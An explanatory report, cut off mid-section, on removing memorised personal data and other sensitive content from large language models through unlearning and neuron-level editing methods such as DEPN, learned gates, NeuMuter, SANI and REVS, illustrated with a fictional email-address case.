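# Removing sensitive information from large language models by unlearning and de-embedding: methods, side effects and computational cost

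## Sensitive information in a language model and what it means to remove it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and during training the model memorises some passages well enough to repeat them word for word. Machine unlearning, usually just "unlearning", is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain information. The field is older than today's chatbots. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace it to privacy regulation and the need to remove particular training examples from systems already in use.

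Requests for removal cover three broad kinds of information. The most familiar is personal data, such as phone numbers or medical details. *REVS* (2024) tested unlearning on email addresses that GPT-J, an open model, had memorised in ordinary training. The second kind is copyrighted text, chiefly books and journalism. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) showed that long parts of copyrighted books can be extracted from four commercial models, and noted that some books are straightforward to extract from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download. The third kind is hazardous technical detail. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) gives as examples cybersecurity vulnerabilities and synthesis routes for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

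These requests differ in scope as well as motive. An email address is a short string that a model either produces or does not, whereas knowledge of how to make a nerve agent has no single wording and may be spread across thousands of documents. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) separates requests to forget particular text sequences from requests to forget everything about a person, a book or a capability. It describes the broader requests as much harder to fulfil, because what must be forgotten is connected to many things worth keeping.

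Most of what follows uses a small fictional example. Ilse Varga is a hydrologist whose email address, ilse.varga@example.org, appeared on a conference page that several dozen other websites copied. A model with about 7 billion parameters was trained on those copies. It completes the address correctly when given the words "For questions about the programme, write to Ilse Varga at". Varga wants her address removed from the model.

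### From tokens to predictions

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An uncommon surname like Varga would probably split into two or more. The model then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) gives an illustrative 7-billion-parameter configuration in which the table has about 32,000 rows, one per token, and each row holds 4,096 numbers.

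The vectors next pass through a stack of transformer blocks, 32 of them in Press's example. Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward layer. Attention lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it, which is how the vector at the final "at" comes to reflect that the sentence is about Ilse Varga and about writing to her. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running sum. After the last block, another matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the scores become probabilities, and the model picks the next token.

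Most methods for removing information work on the feed-forward layer. This layer multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix to get a list about four times as long, passes each entry through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Press has 16,384 neurons in each feed-forward layer and about 524,000 across all 32 layers. A weight, or parameter, is one of the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. Each neuron has 4,096 weights for its input and another 4,096 through which it adds to the running sum, so the feed-forward layers hold about 4.3 billion of the model's 6.7 billion weights.

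### How a model comes to memorise

Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The training program runs the model on a batch of text and computes a loss, a number that rises as the model assigns less probability to the tokens that come next. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The program adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. Press cites a rule of thumb that a model of this size needs about 130 billion tokens of training text.

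A language model learns an address through the same training procedure as it learns English. A training step that makes "varga" more likely after "write to Ilse Varga at" lowers the loss in the same way as a step that improves the model's grammar. Later batches then change the weights again, which erases much of what any one passage contributed.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied why models retain some passages. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and saved checkpoints, and counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For each model they compared four groups of 32 passages: memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, memorised passages that occurred five times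 or fewer, and two control groups that the finished model could not reproduce.

Memorised passages differed from the controls in alignment, which measures how closely the weight change caused by a passage points in the direction that makes the same passage easier to predict. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, alignment in the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised passages, around 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for controls. Updates from the rest of the training data kept pushing against the frequent passages, so each new copy restored what those updates had weakened. The rare passages lay in directions that other text mostly left unchanged, which would explain how a model can retain a passage that appeared only a handful of times in training. The losses of memorised passages diverged from those of the controls within the first 1% of training.

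These measurements use small samples and come from simulated updates at saved checkpoints, since nobody can replay the original run in full. Eichin and colleagues also failed to reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that an earlier dataset listed as memorised, apparently because small numerical differences changed a few tokens. A strict pass-or-fail test of memorisation is therefore fragile, and so is any test of whether a passage has been removed.

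Model size also affects memorisation. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters under the same training conditions. The smaller model repeated random excerpts exactly so rarely that the comparison used a looser measure of overlap, and the smaller model memorised less on that measure too. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, a model can also piece a memory together from passages that only partly overlap, so removing exact duplicates before training is not enough to prevent memorisation.

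Researchers disagree about how much of a threat this poses to ordinary people. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, argues that the danger of word-for-word leaks is overstated because exact extraction usually requires considerable repetition in the training data, and that text appearing there fewer than four times poses no significant risk. The rare passages that Pythia memorised are exceptions, but Eichin and colleagues looked specifically for exceptions, so their sample doesn't show how common they are. Someone whose address appears on one obscure page is probably safe, while Varga is at greater risk because several dozen copies are in circulation.

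### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Where among 6.7 billion weights does the address sit? Much of the later work starts from an answer that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed. They wrote the feed-forward layer, leaving out minor terms, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the vector that enters the layer, K and V are the two weight matrices, and f is the non-linear function, which in their model sets negative numbers to zero. Each neuron owns one row of K, its key, and one row of V, its value. Multiplying x by a key gives a number that is large when the input resembles the pattern in that key. This number, the neuron's coefficient, then scales the neuron's value, and the layer's output is the sum of all the scaled values. The key detects a pattern and the value writes something in response. In Varga's case,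 some keys would respond to her name in a sentence about contacting her, and their values would raise the probability of the tokens that spell the address.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text to see whether trained keys and values mean anything, which the algebra alone does not show. They drew 160 of the model's 65,536 keys at random, collected the 25 sentence openings that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower nine layers generally responded to surface features such as a shared last word, and keys in the upper layers to subject matter. For example, a key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", while one in the top layer responded to passages about television shows that had no obvious wording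 in common.

The evidence on values is weaker. Multiplying a value by the model's output matrix ranks the vocabulary, and the top token can then be compared with the word that followed the key's strongest example. In the upper layers, the two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is a small minority but far more than the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, agreement was close to zero, possibly because those layers represent words differently from the output.

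Neurons also act in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron. Ilse Varga's address therefore probably comes from many neurons in several layers rather than from a single neuron, and most of those neurons probably contribute to other outputs too.

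The account is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates it in almost the same form, as one interpretation of what the layer does. But it does not explain everything. Eichin and colleagues found that memorisation and forgetting were concentrated in the lower layers, and the small set of parameters they disabled to stop Pythia from reciting memorised text was in attention as well as feed-forward parts. These findings do not fit well with an account in which the values are interpretable mainly in the upper layers.

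### Why deleting the record is not enough

If the company behind the model deletes the conference page and every copy of it from its dataset, the model will answer exactly as before, because the weights are a separate file and the model doesn't consult the training text when it runs. Training on the page made many tiny adjustments to the weights. These are mixed with the adjustments from all the other text, so there is no separate entry to find and delete. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats deleting a source record and removing its influence as separate operations that need separate evidence.

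The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, has said that personal data "may still remain 'absorbed' in the parameters of the model". *Short paper* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a review of data-protection law as it applies to trained models, quotes this statement and adds that a model may also retain nothing from a record it was trained on. Whoever handles a request therefore has to examine the model itself, not just the dataset.

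The legal demand comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure. A person may ask an organisation that controls their data to erase it without undue delay. The organisation normally has one month to respond and can extend that by two more. The right applies on six grounds, such as when the person has withdrawn consent or the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose. It has five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims.

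The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) describes how deletion works in practice. Thirty-two authorities took part, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. The seven recurring problems are mostly administrative, such as missing procedures, untrained staff and unclear retention periods, and none concerns trained models. But half of the authorities raised concerns about back-ups, and organisations that struggle to delete a name from a back-up will probably also struggle to delete it from a neural network.

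Legal scholars and regulators disagree about what Article 17 requires of a model. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, one group of legal scholars holds that a person can demand full retraining, since no other method has a proven guarantee. The French authority, CNIL, however, accepts that the cost of retraining may justify refusing the request. CNIL also suggests that a company may often be able to show that it cannot identify a particular person inside its model. Grasshoff and colleagues consider this argument a dangerous loophole if courts read it broadly. It seems less convincing in a case like Varga's, where anyone can get the address by typing half a sentence. The GDPR covers only personal data. Disputes over protected text fall under copyright law, and the demand to remove hazardous detail comes mainly from concern about misuse.

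### What counts as unlearning

An unlearning method usually uses two sets of examples. The forget set represents the information to remove. In Varga's case, it contains the sentence from the conference page and perhaps some direct questions about her address. The retain set represents what the model should keep, and might include other people's public contact details, text on hydrology and a broad sample of ordinary prose.

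In the older literature, the forget set was part of the training data, which permits a precise definition of unlearning. Xu and colleagues write D for the training data, D_f for the part to forget and D_r for the rest. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to have the same probability distribution as a reference model retrained on D_r alone. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Matching the reference model's answers on a list of test prompts is far from enough to meet this definition.

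The sure way to meet this standard is to retrain all or part of the model without the unwanted data. The best-known partial scheme, SISA, divides the dataset into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines their outputs. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the record. In its inventors' tests on image and tabular data, SISA greatly reduced the computation needed for retraining. But a developer has to choose such a scheme before training begins, and Lizzo and Heck consider it rarely practical for large language models.

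Approximate unlearning changes the weights that already exist so that the result resembles the retrained model, without a guarantee. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, put the task as finding an output distribution p_u as close as possible to p*, the distribution of the ideal retrained model. In practice p* is hardly ever available, because building it is the very expense that everyone hopes to avoid. Most methods that rely on further training therefore minimise a substitute:

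λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r

Here L_f is small when the model no longer produces the forget set, L_r is small when it still does well on the retain set, and the two λ's set the balance between them. Some methods add a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

A further difficulty with language models is that requests are often to remove a fact rather than a specific record. Nobody may know which of the billions of training passages mentioned Varga's address. The operator then has to write the forget set, and one that is easy to write may leave out passages that contributed to the model's knowledge of the address.

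A successful method meets four aims. It must be effective, meaning that the model no longer gives the address in reply to the prompts in the forget set. It must generalize, so that the model also does not give the address when someone rephrases the question, for instance by asking how to reach the hydrologist from that conference. *Align-then-Unlearn* (2025) observes that methods aimed at particular output sequences often fail to generalize in this way. The method must also preserve utility, which is the model's performance on everything it was not asked to forget, including close neighbours such as the addresses of Varga's colleagues. Finally, it must take less computation than retraining, or there would be little reason to accept an approximation. Meeting only some of these aims is easy. Setting every weight to zero would remove the address along with everything else the model learned,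 and leaving the model unchanged would preserve its utility with no computation.

### The meaning of "de-embedding"

In this report, "de-embedding" means unlearning that first locates the neurons or weights holding the information and then changes them, by switching them off, rewriting them or retraining only them. The term has no settled definition in this literature. Press uses it for the model's last step, which turns the final vector into a set of scores over the vocabulary. That step is more usually called "unembedding", as in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), and is unrelated to unlearning.

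Researchers who do this usually call it localized unlearning, model editing or knowledge erasure. These terms overlap but are not interchangeable. Qiu and colleagues point out that model editing aims for a specific new answer, whereas unlearning need not replace the old one. For example, editing might make the model give the conference's general enquiries address when someone asks for Varga's, while unlearning would leave it with no particular answer. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) use the term "knowledge erasure" in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, and their work comes closest to the literal sense of de-embedding. They suspect that erased knowledge often returns partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer.

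Locating the information first could limit how much of the model an operator has to change. If 300 neurons carried most of Varga's address, they would account for about 2.5 million weights, and an operator who found them could leave more than 99.9% of the model untouched. However, Ren and colleagues class methods of this type as suppressing information rather than removing it.

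## Finding the neurons that produce a secret and switching them off

The simplest form of de-embedding scores each neuron by its contribution to a secret and then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero, a step called ablation. Ablation removes the neuron's term from the sum that makes up the feed-forward layer's output, so the neuron no longer raises the probability of any word. An operator can zero the neuron's activation each time the model runs, or permanently replace its value (the row of weights that the activation multiplies) with zeros. Both give the same output, but anyone with a copy of the weights can skip the run-time step, whereas the row of zeros is part of every copy.

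Two early versions of this method date from 2023. *DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues) looked for the neurons responsible for private details in emails, while *Dissecting Large Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots) looked for those responsible for whole skills, such as programming. Later methods differ mainly in how they choose neurons and what they do to them.

### How DEPN scores a neuron

DEPN splits a sentence into a context X and a secret Y. In Varga's case, X is the sentence from the conference page up to her address, and Y is the tokens of the address. The model gives Y a probability, P(Y | X), and DEPN has to work out how much of that probability depends on each neuron.

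An obvious measure is the gradient of that probability with respect to the neuron's activation, which is another name for its coefficient. This can mislead when the model has memorised the secret well. If the model is almost certain of the address, a small change to any single neuron makes hardly any difference, and even an essential neuron has a gradient near zero. Wu and colleagues therefore raise the activation from zero to its actual value and accumulate the gradient on the way:

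Att(n) = ∫₀^β ∂P(Y | X, a)/∂a da

Here β is the actual activation of neuron n, and a is the value that moves from 0 to β. Computing the integral exactly is impractical, so they replace it with a sum over m equally spaced steps, with m = 20:

Att(n) ≈ (β/m) · Σⱼ ∂P(Y | X, a = jβ/m)/∂a, for j = 1, …, m

If all the other neurons keep their usual activations, the exact integral equals how much the secret's probability would fall if this neuron were set to zero. Measuring this drop directly would take a separate run for each of the roughly 524,000 neurons in Varga's model, whereas a single gradient calculation covers many neurons at once.

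Earlier attribution methods scored one token at a time. An email address or phone number has several tokens, so DEPN divides each token's gradient by that token's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the gradient of the whole secret's log probability.

To remove several secrets together, DEPN selects neurons for each sentence according to their scores, then zeroes the z neurons selected most often. The operator has to choose z, and the best choice depends on the model's size and how long it trained.

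### A small example

Suppose that the probability of Varga's address depends on three neurons, A, B and C, with activations a, b and c:

P = σ(−3 + 3a + 0.5b + 0c)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. For the sentence about Varga, the actual activations are 2, 2 and 5, which gives P = σ(4) = 0.98. The scores in the table are calculated with four steps instead of twenty.

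| Neuron | Actual activation | Gradient at ¼ | Gradient at ½ | Gradient at ¾ | Gradient at full activation | Score | P with the neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.705 | 0.590 | 0.210 | 0.053 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| B | 2 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

For neuron A, the score is (2/4) × (0.705 + 0.590 + 0.210 + 0.053) = 0.78. C is the most active neuron, but it has no effect on the address, perhaps because it responds to any sentence about conferences. A's gradient at full activation is only 0.053, which makes it look unimportant, but the gradient is larger at lower activations, where the prediction is still uncertain. With z = 1, DEPN would zero A, and the probability of the address would fall by 0.86, from 0.98 to 0.12. The four-step score of 0.78 underestimates this drop, while twenty steps would give 0.85.

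In a real model, the address would depend on many more than three neurons, and they would interact across layers.

### What DEPN achieved

Wu and colleagues tested DEPN on BERT-base, an older and much smaller model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They trained it on the Enron emails, a public collection of more than 500,000 messages from an American energy company, and picked 20 phone numbers that it had memorised. They then zeroed 200 of the model's 36,864 feed-forward neurons.

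Their measure of leakage was exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

The rank is the true number's position in a list of all possible numbers, sorted from most to least probable according to the model. Exposure falls by one point each time the rank doubles. Average exposure fell from 15.74 to 9.78, so a typical number moved about 62 times further down the list. Perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well, went only from 3.07 to 3.11 on a sample of the emails. But a BERT that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.58, so the edited model still strongly favoured the true numbers.

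The results for other kinds of information were mixed. For 100 randomly chosen sentences, perplexity rose from 2.30 to 3.67, compared with 10.05 for the model that had never seen them. The scores for names are hard to interpret because the published values (1.21 before and 1.15 after) exceed 1, the maximum the stated formula allows.

DEPN looks less precise than its main result suggests when it is compared with disabling random neurons. When Wu and colleagues zeroed 200 neurons at random, the same number that DEPN disables, exposure still fell from 15.54 to 12.48, and perplexity stayed at 3.07. Choosing the right neurons therefore accounted for less than half of DEPN's reduction in exposure.

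The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. In one test, the phone numbers had all followed "Contact me at" in the training data, and with that prompt exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77. It fell only from 13.41 to 12.96 with "My phone number is" and from 13.04 to 12.84 with "You can call me at". Wu and colleagues describe this as robustness because exposure fell for every prompt, but most of the protection disappeared when the prompt's wording changed. Someone who asked for Varga's address in different words would probably still get it.

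Repetition in the training data makes a secret easier to reduce but harder to remove completely. Exposure fell by about a third, from 23.15 to 15.59, for phone numbers that occurred at least ten times, and by less than a quarter for rarer numbers. But 15.59 is still above 15, the level at which Wu and colleagues counted a number as memorised. Varga's address is like the frequent numbers because it was copied many times.

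Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, tried DEPN on three newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on English texts about invented people, then asked for the people's jobs, phone numbers and email addresses in six languages. Their leakage score is the average of 1/rank over the tokens of a secret, so a model that ranks every correct token first scores 1. DEPN reduced the score by 23.2% in English but by only 10.0% to 13.8% in the other languages. In Llama 3.1-8B, the English score fell from 0.62 to 0.49 while perplexity rose from 20.77 to 23.88, a much larger increase than in BERT.

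Dong and colleagues traced part of the leakage to neurons that matter in only one language. They computed attribution scores separately for six languages and divided the high-scoring neurons into those shared by all six and those specific to one. Zeroing both kinds reduced leakage by 23.3% to 31.6% on average. For Chinese questions to Qwen2.5-7B, the leakage score fell from 0.63 to 0.39, compared with 0.54 under DEPN.

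### Comparing activity on two sets of text

DEPN scores neurons only on the secret, so it can select a neuron that is just as important for ordinary text. Selective pruning also scores neurons on the retain set. In *Dissecting Language Models*, the full account of the method, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) divide a neuron's importance for the forget set by its importance for the retain set. Importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation, which can be computed without gradients. A neuron like C would get a low score if it fires for every sentence about conferences, because it would be active on both sets.

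They removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each round, partly because other neurons can take over the function of those already removed. In OPT-6.7B, an open model of about the same size as Varga's, programming accuracy fell by about 80% and accuracy on general text by 20%. When they stopped at a 5% drop in general accuracy, programming accuracy had fallen by only about 35%. Those figures are for a broad skill, and removing a single address is a much narrower task.

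### Learning which neurons to switch off

Gradient attribution and selective pruning score each neuron separately, so they can miss neurons that seem unimportant individually but may store a secret together. In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead used training to find the whole set at once. They attached a gate to every neuron, froze the model's weights and trained only the gates. A gate of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged and a gate of 0 switches it off.

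Training needs small, gradual adjustments, and a switch with only two positions does not allow them. The method therefore uses a smooth approximation. Each neuron i has one trainable number, αᵢ, and its gate is

sᵢ = σ((log(uᵢ/(1 − uᵢ)) + log αᵢ)/β)

mᵢ = min(1, max(0, sᵢ(ζ − γ) + γ))

where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and β (unrelated to the activation in DEPN's formula) controls how sharply the gate switches. The second line stretches sᵢ slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the ends. With the usual values, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, an sᵢ of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, while 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. Most gates end up fully open or fully closed, yet training can still move them. After training, the random term drops out and each gate has a fixed position.

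Training alternates between an objective that lowers the probability of the secret's tokens and one that raises the probability of the training text as a whole. Both include a penalty, ηR, where R grows with the expected share of closed gates. The penalty keeps the number of closed gates small, because closing a gate is worthwhile only if it reduces the secret's probability by enough to outweigh the added penalty, so a larger η results in fewer closed gates.

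Chen and colleagues used two GPT-Neo models, which continue text as today's chatbots do but have only 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The secrets were names and email addresses from the Enron emails, and people, laws, dates and places from cases before the European Court of Human Rights. The table shows the percentage of tokens each model predicted correctly before and after the researchers switched off the selected neurons.

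| Text and model | Private tokens | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases, 125M | 31.9 → 18.1 | 59.1 → 50.2 |
| Court cases, 1.3B | 63.3 → 20.0 | 80.0 → 74.7 |
| Enron, 125M | 45.8 → 5.6 | 55.6 → 52.4 |
| Enron, 1.3B | 52.2 → 17.7 | 67.1 → 63.2 |

These reductions are larger than DEPN's, although the measures differ and performance on other text also fell, most of all in the small model trained on court cases. In one example, the prompt gave one person's email address and name, then a second person's address, and asked for the second person's name. The original model answered correctly, but the edited model gave a garbled copy of the first person's name from the prompt.

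The selected neurons were spread almost evenly over the layers, and a much larger share of them were in feed-forward parts than in attention. Gradient attribution instead found neurons concentrated near the end of the model. In BERT, about 80% of the neurons that DEPN found were in the top three of the twelve layers after training for six epochs (complete passes through the data), and Dong and colleagues found a similar concentration. The difference may come from the methods as much as from the models.

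### Testing whether the right neurons were found

The random ablations in BERT show that a drop in leakage does not prove that a method has found where a secret is stored. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem by planting secrets in known neurons. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of neurons and trained only their values until the model had memorised the sentence. They could then count how many of those neurons each localization method recovered.

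Chang and colleagues compared five methods, including gradient attribution, learned gates and a brute-force search that zeroed neurons to see the effect. A second test used passages that models had memorised in ordinary training. The neurons responsible for those passages are unknown, so the researchers switched off the ones each method selected and measured how much the model forgot of the target passage and of other memorised passages. Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order, with learned gates first. This is good evidence that the gates find neurons that help produce memorised text, although ordinary training may not distribute a memory the way the random planting in the first test did.

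Switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected by learned gates in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. In a model like the one that memorised Varga's address, that is about 2,600 neurons, and more than 40% of the passage would remain. All five methods also damaged other memorised passages, so the neurons they selected were not specific to one passage.

### Turning neurons down with NeuMuter

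Full ablation treats every selected neuron alike, however much it contributes to the secret. *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces NeuMuter, which learns similar gates but keeps their intermediate values. A neuron with a gate of 0.2 works at a fifth of its normal strength. Multiplying the neuron's value by 0.2 has the same effect, so an operator could write the change into the weights.

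NeuMuter also deals with a common practical problem, which is that the operator may no longer have the original training data to use as a retain set. It builds a substitute from the forget set. BERT goes through each passage and replaces its tokens one by one with its own guesses, producing five "neighbours" that keep the grammar and general subject but lose the specific facts. A neighbour of the sentence about Varga might tell the reader to write to somebody else at some other address. Training the gates then minimises

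log P(forget set) + λ · KL(neighbours) + ηR

The first term falls as the forget set becomes less likely. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on the neighbours have moved from the original ones. It protects neurons used for grammar and other general functions, since predicting the neighbours also relies on them. R again penalises closed gates. Hou and colleagues set λ to 500 and η to 5.

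After training, NeuMuter sorts the gates from most closed to most open and selects neurons until their gate values add up to 5% of the total. This selects about 1% of the feed-forward neurons, and NeuMuter returns the rest to full strength.

The main tests used GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and 32 memorised passages of 200 tokens each. Hou and colleagues ran every method until the model reproduced the passages no better than unfamiliar text. Average accuracy on nine standard tasks, such as science questions, then fell by 0.42% in the smallest model and 0.1% in the largest.

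Gradient attribution followed by ablation did much worse than NeuMuter, leaving the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a perplexity of 246 on general text, compared with 18 for NeuMuter. In the largest model the figures were 341 and 17. Perplexity hardly changed when DEPN was used on BERT, but DEPN switched off at most 200 neurons and left the phone numbers far more exposed than in a model that had never seen them. Hou and colleagues targeted long passages instead of short strings, and required the passages to look unfamiliar to the model. Gradient attribution may well be harmless when only a little information has to be removed.

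NeuMuter also helps explain the disagreement over layers. It selected more neurons in the early blocks than in the later ones. But muting the first ten blocks of the 1.3-billion-parameter model reduced the share of correctly predicted tokens by only 2.26%, while muting later blocks reduced it by 55.03%. The number of neurons selected in a layer is therefore a poor measure of how much that layer contributes to recall. Placing gates in only eight blocks worked about as well as placing them in every block.

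Hou and colleagues also tested NeuMuter on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can train a reference model on data that leaves some of them out. After NeuMuter removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors from models as large as Llama-2-7B, the models' answers were close to those of the reference model, and their utility stayed near its original level.

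### Resetting neurons and repairing the model with SANI

*Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) describes SANI, a method that uses a cruder erasing step and puts more effort into repair. SANI randomly resets half the neurons in the model's last layer, on the assumption that this layer holds fine detail and lower layers hold general knowledge of language. It then trains the model again on its original data, but the model doesn't have to predict any term on a blacklist of sensitive terms, though these terms can still appear as context for predicting other words. Because SANI does not search for the neurons that hold a secret, it falls outside de-embedding as defined here.

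The first test simulated a hospital that wants to share a model trained on patient records. Boutet and Magnana trained BERT and a small GPT-2 on 928 discharge summaries for 64 epochs, then applied SANI for up to about a fifth as long. On a privacy scale where 1 means that the model predicts no identifying terms, one epoch of SANI raised BERT's score by about 0.3. By the end, the score was close to that of a model never trained to predict the identifiers, and accuracy on masked words had returned to its earlier level.

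The reset seems to account for less than half of the early gain. Repair training without any reset raised privacy by about 0.2 in the first epoch. But it then fell behind SANI and never reached its level, so disrupting the old weights did help.

A second test removed 380 names and other terms from an ordinary BERT, using books known to be in its training data. The model produced these terms 470,000 times before the removal, 60,000 times after one epoch and 30,000 times after two. The removal did not noticeably change its accuracy at recognising emotions in tweets after further training for that task. But most of the reduction came from terms that the books repeated very often. The model produced the rarest terms slightly more often than before, perhaps because removing the frequent ones left fewer candidates to choose from. That is a poor result for privacy, since a private person's details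 are more likely to be rare. SANI also needs the original training data and a complete list of what to remove, and that list must be kept safe because it would contain details such as Varga's address.

### Stronger erasure takes more neurons

Removing more of a secret requires disabling more neurons. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the penalty on closed gates, recall of private details in the court cases fell steadily and approached zero once about 3.5% of neurons were off. By 2%, however, recall of other text had already begun to decline, and it worsened with each further reduction in leakage. The team settled for disabling a smaller set of neurons, which left some of the private information in place.

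The number of secrets matters too. Wu and colleagues repeated their BERT experiment with larger batches of phone numbers:

| Phone numbers | Neurons zeroed | Exposure | Perplexity after editing (3.07 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 15.74 → 9.78 | 3.11 |
| 100 | 500 | 12.46 → 10.47 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 8.32 → 8.03 | 3.81 |

With 1,000 phone numbers, the edit disabled more than 5% of the feed-forward neurons, raised perplexity by about a quarter and reduced exposure by less than 4%. The larger batches started with lower exposure, so there was less to remove, but the trend is still clear. Voting probably makes the problem worse, because it tends to select neurons shared by many sentences rather than those that matter for only one phone number.

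Learned gates work better when many passages must be removed. Hou and colleagues used NeuMuter to remove 256 passages from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, and accuracy on standard tasks fell by about 1%. Performance declined slightly when they removed more than 32 passages and NeuMuter had to select more neurons.

The sets are also large. Dong and colleagues needed 2.7% to 4.5% of all neurons to reduce leakage by less than a third. That would be roughly 14,000 to 24,000 neurons in Varga's model, although the sets Dong and colleagues used covered the details of many people, not just one address.

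### Neurons with more than one purpose

Disabling thousands of neurons to remove a secret can harm other abilities, because a single neuron can serve more than one purpose. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) looked at what individual neurons in Gemma-2b respond to when the model works on mathematics and on Python programming. Two neurons that fired strongly for programming keywords and brackets also fired for numbers, so zeroing them to remove programming would also interfere with arithmetic.

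They then tried selective pruning on four models with between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters. It removed mathematics while keeping programming fairly well. When they tried to remove programming and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of their neurons. In a model like the one that memorised Varga's address, that would be about 50 neurons. Yet models can lose some large sets of neurons without much harm, as a later section explains, so the share of neurons disabled is a poor guide to the damage.

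The neurons linked to private details overlap in a similar way. Chen and colleagues found gates for two separate groups of dates, and the gates selected largely the same neurons. Dates and people's names had fewer neurons in common. The selected neurons therefore seem to belong to a category of information more than to a particular fact. If email addresses work the same way, switching off the neurons behind Varga's address could also affect her colleagues' public contact addresses, which the model is supposed to keep. An operator would have to test those addresses directly, since average accuracy on general text would hardly change if the model lost them.

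One response is to leave a shared neuron in place and correct it only when it appears to be serving the unwanted purpose. Li and colleagues recorded each neuron's typical range of activations on the forget set and on the retain set. When an activation looks more like the forget set, their method, Neuron Adjust, usually shifts it towards the range for the retain set. When they used it to remove programming ability, it preserved other skills better than selective pruning did. However, Neuron Adjust corrects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the correction.

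## Rewriting the weights that hold a fact

An operator can change only the part of a neuron that supports the secret, rather than switching off the whole neuron, which also serves other purposes. The methods in this section calculate such a change and add it to the weights, without fine-tuning the model on a forget set. *REVS* was designed for short strings such as email addresses. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit were developed in research on correcting outdated facts, and researchers later used them for unlearning.

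### How REVS edits a neuron

REVS starts by choosing which tokens to suppress. Nobody can reconstruct an address without all of its tokens, so REVS targets only the two rarest. It estimates rarity from a token's number in the vocabulary, because common tokens usually have low numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer splits lewis.david@email.com into "le", "wis", ".d", "avid", "@email" and ".com", and REVS picks "wis" and "avid". It leaves the domain alone because many other addresses share it. Suppose one of the two tokens from Varga's address is "arga".

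The next steps multiply the model's internal vectors, including each neuron's value n, by the unembedding matrix U to see which tokens they promote. The result is approximate, especially in the lower layers.
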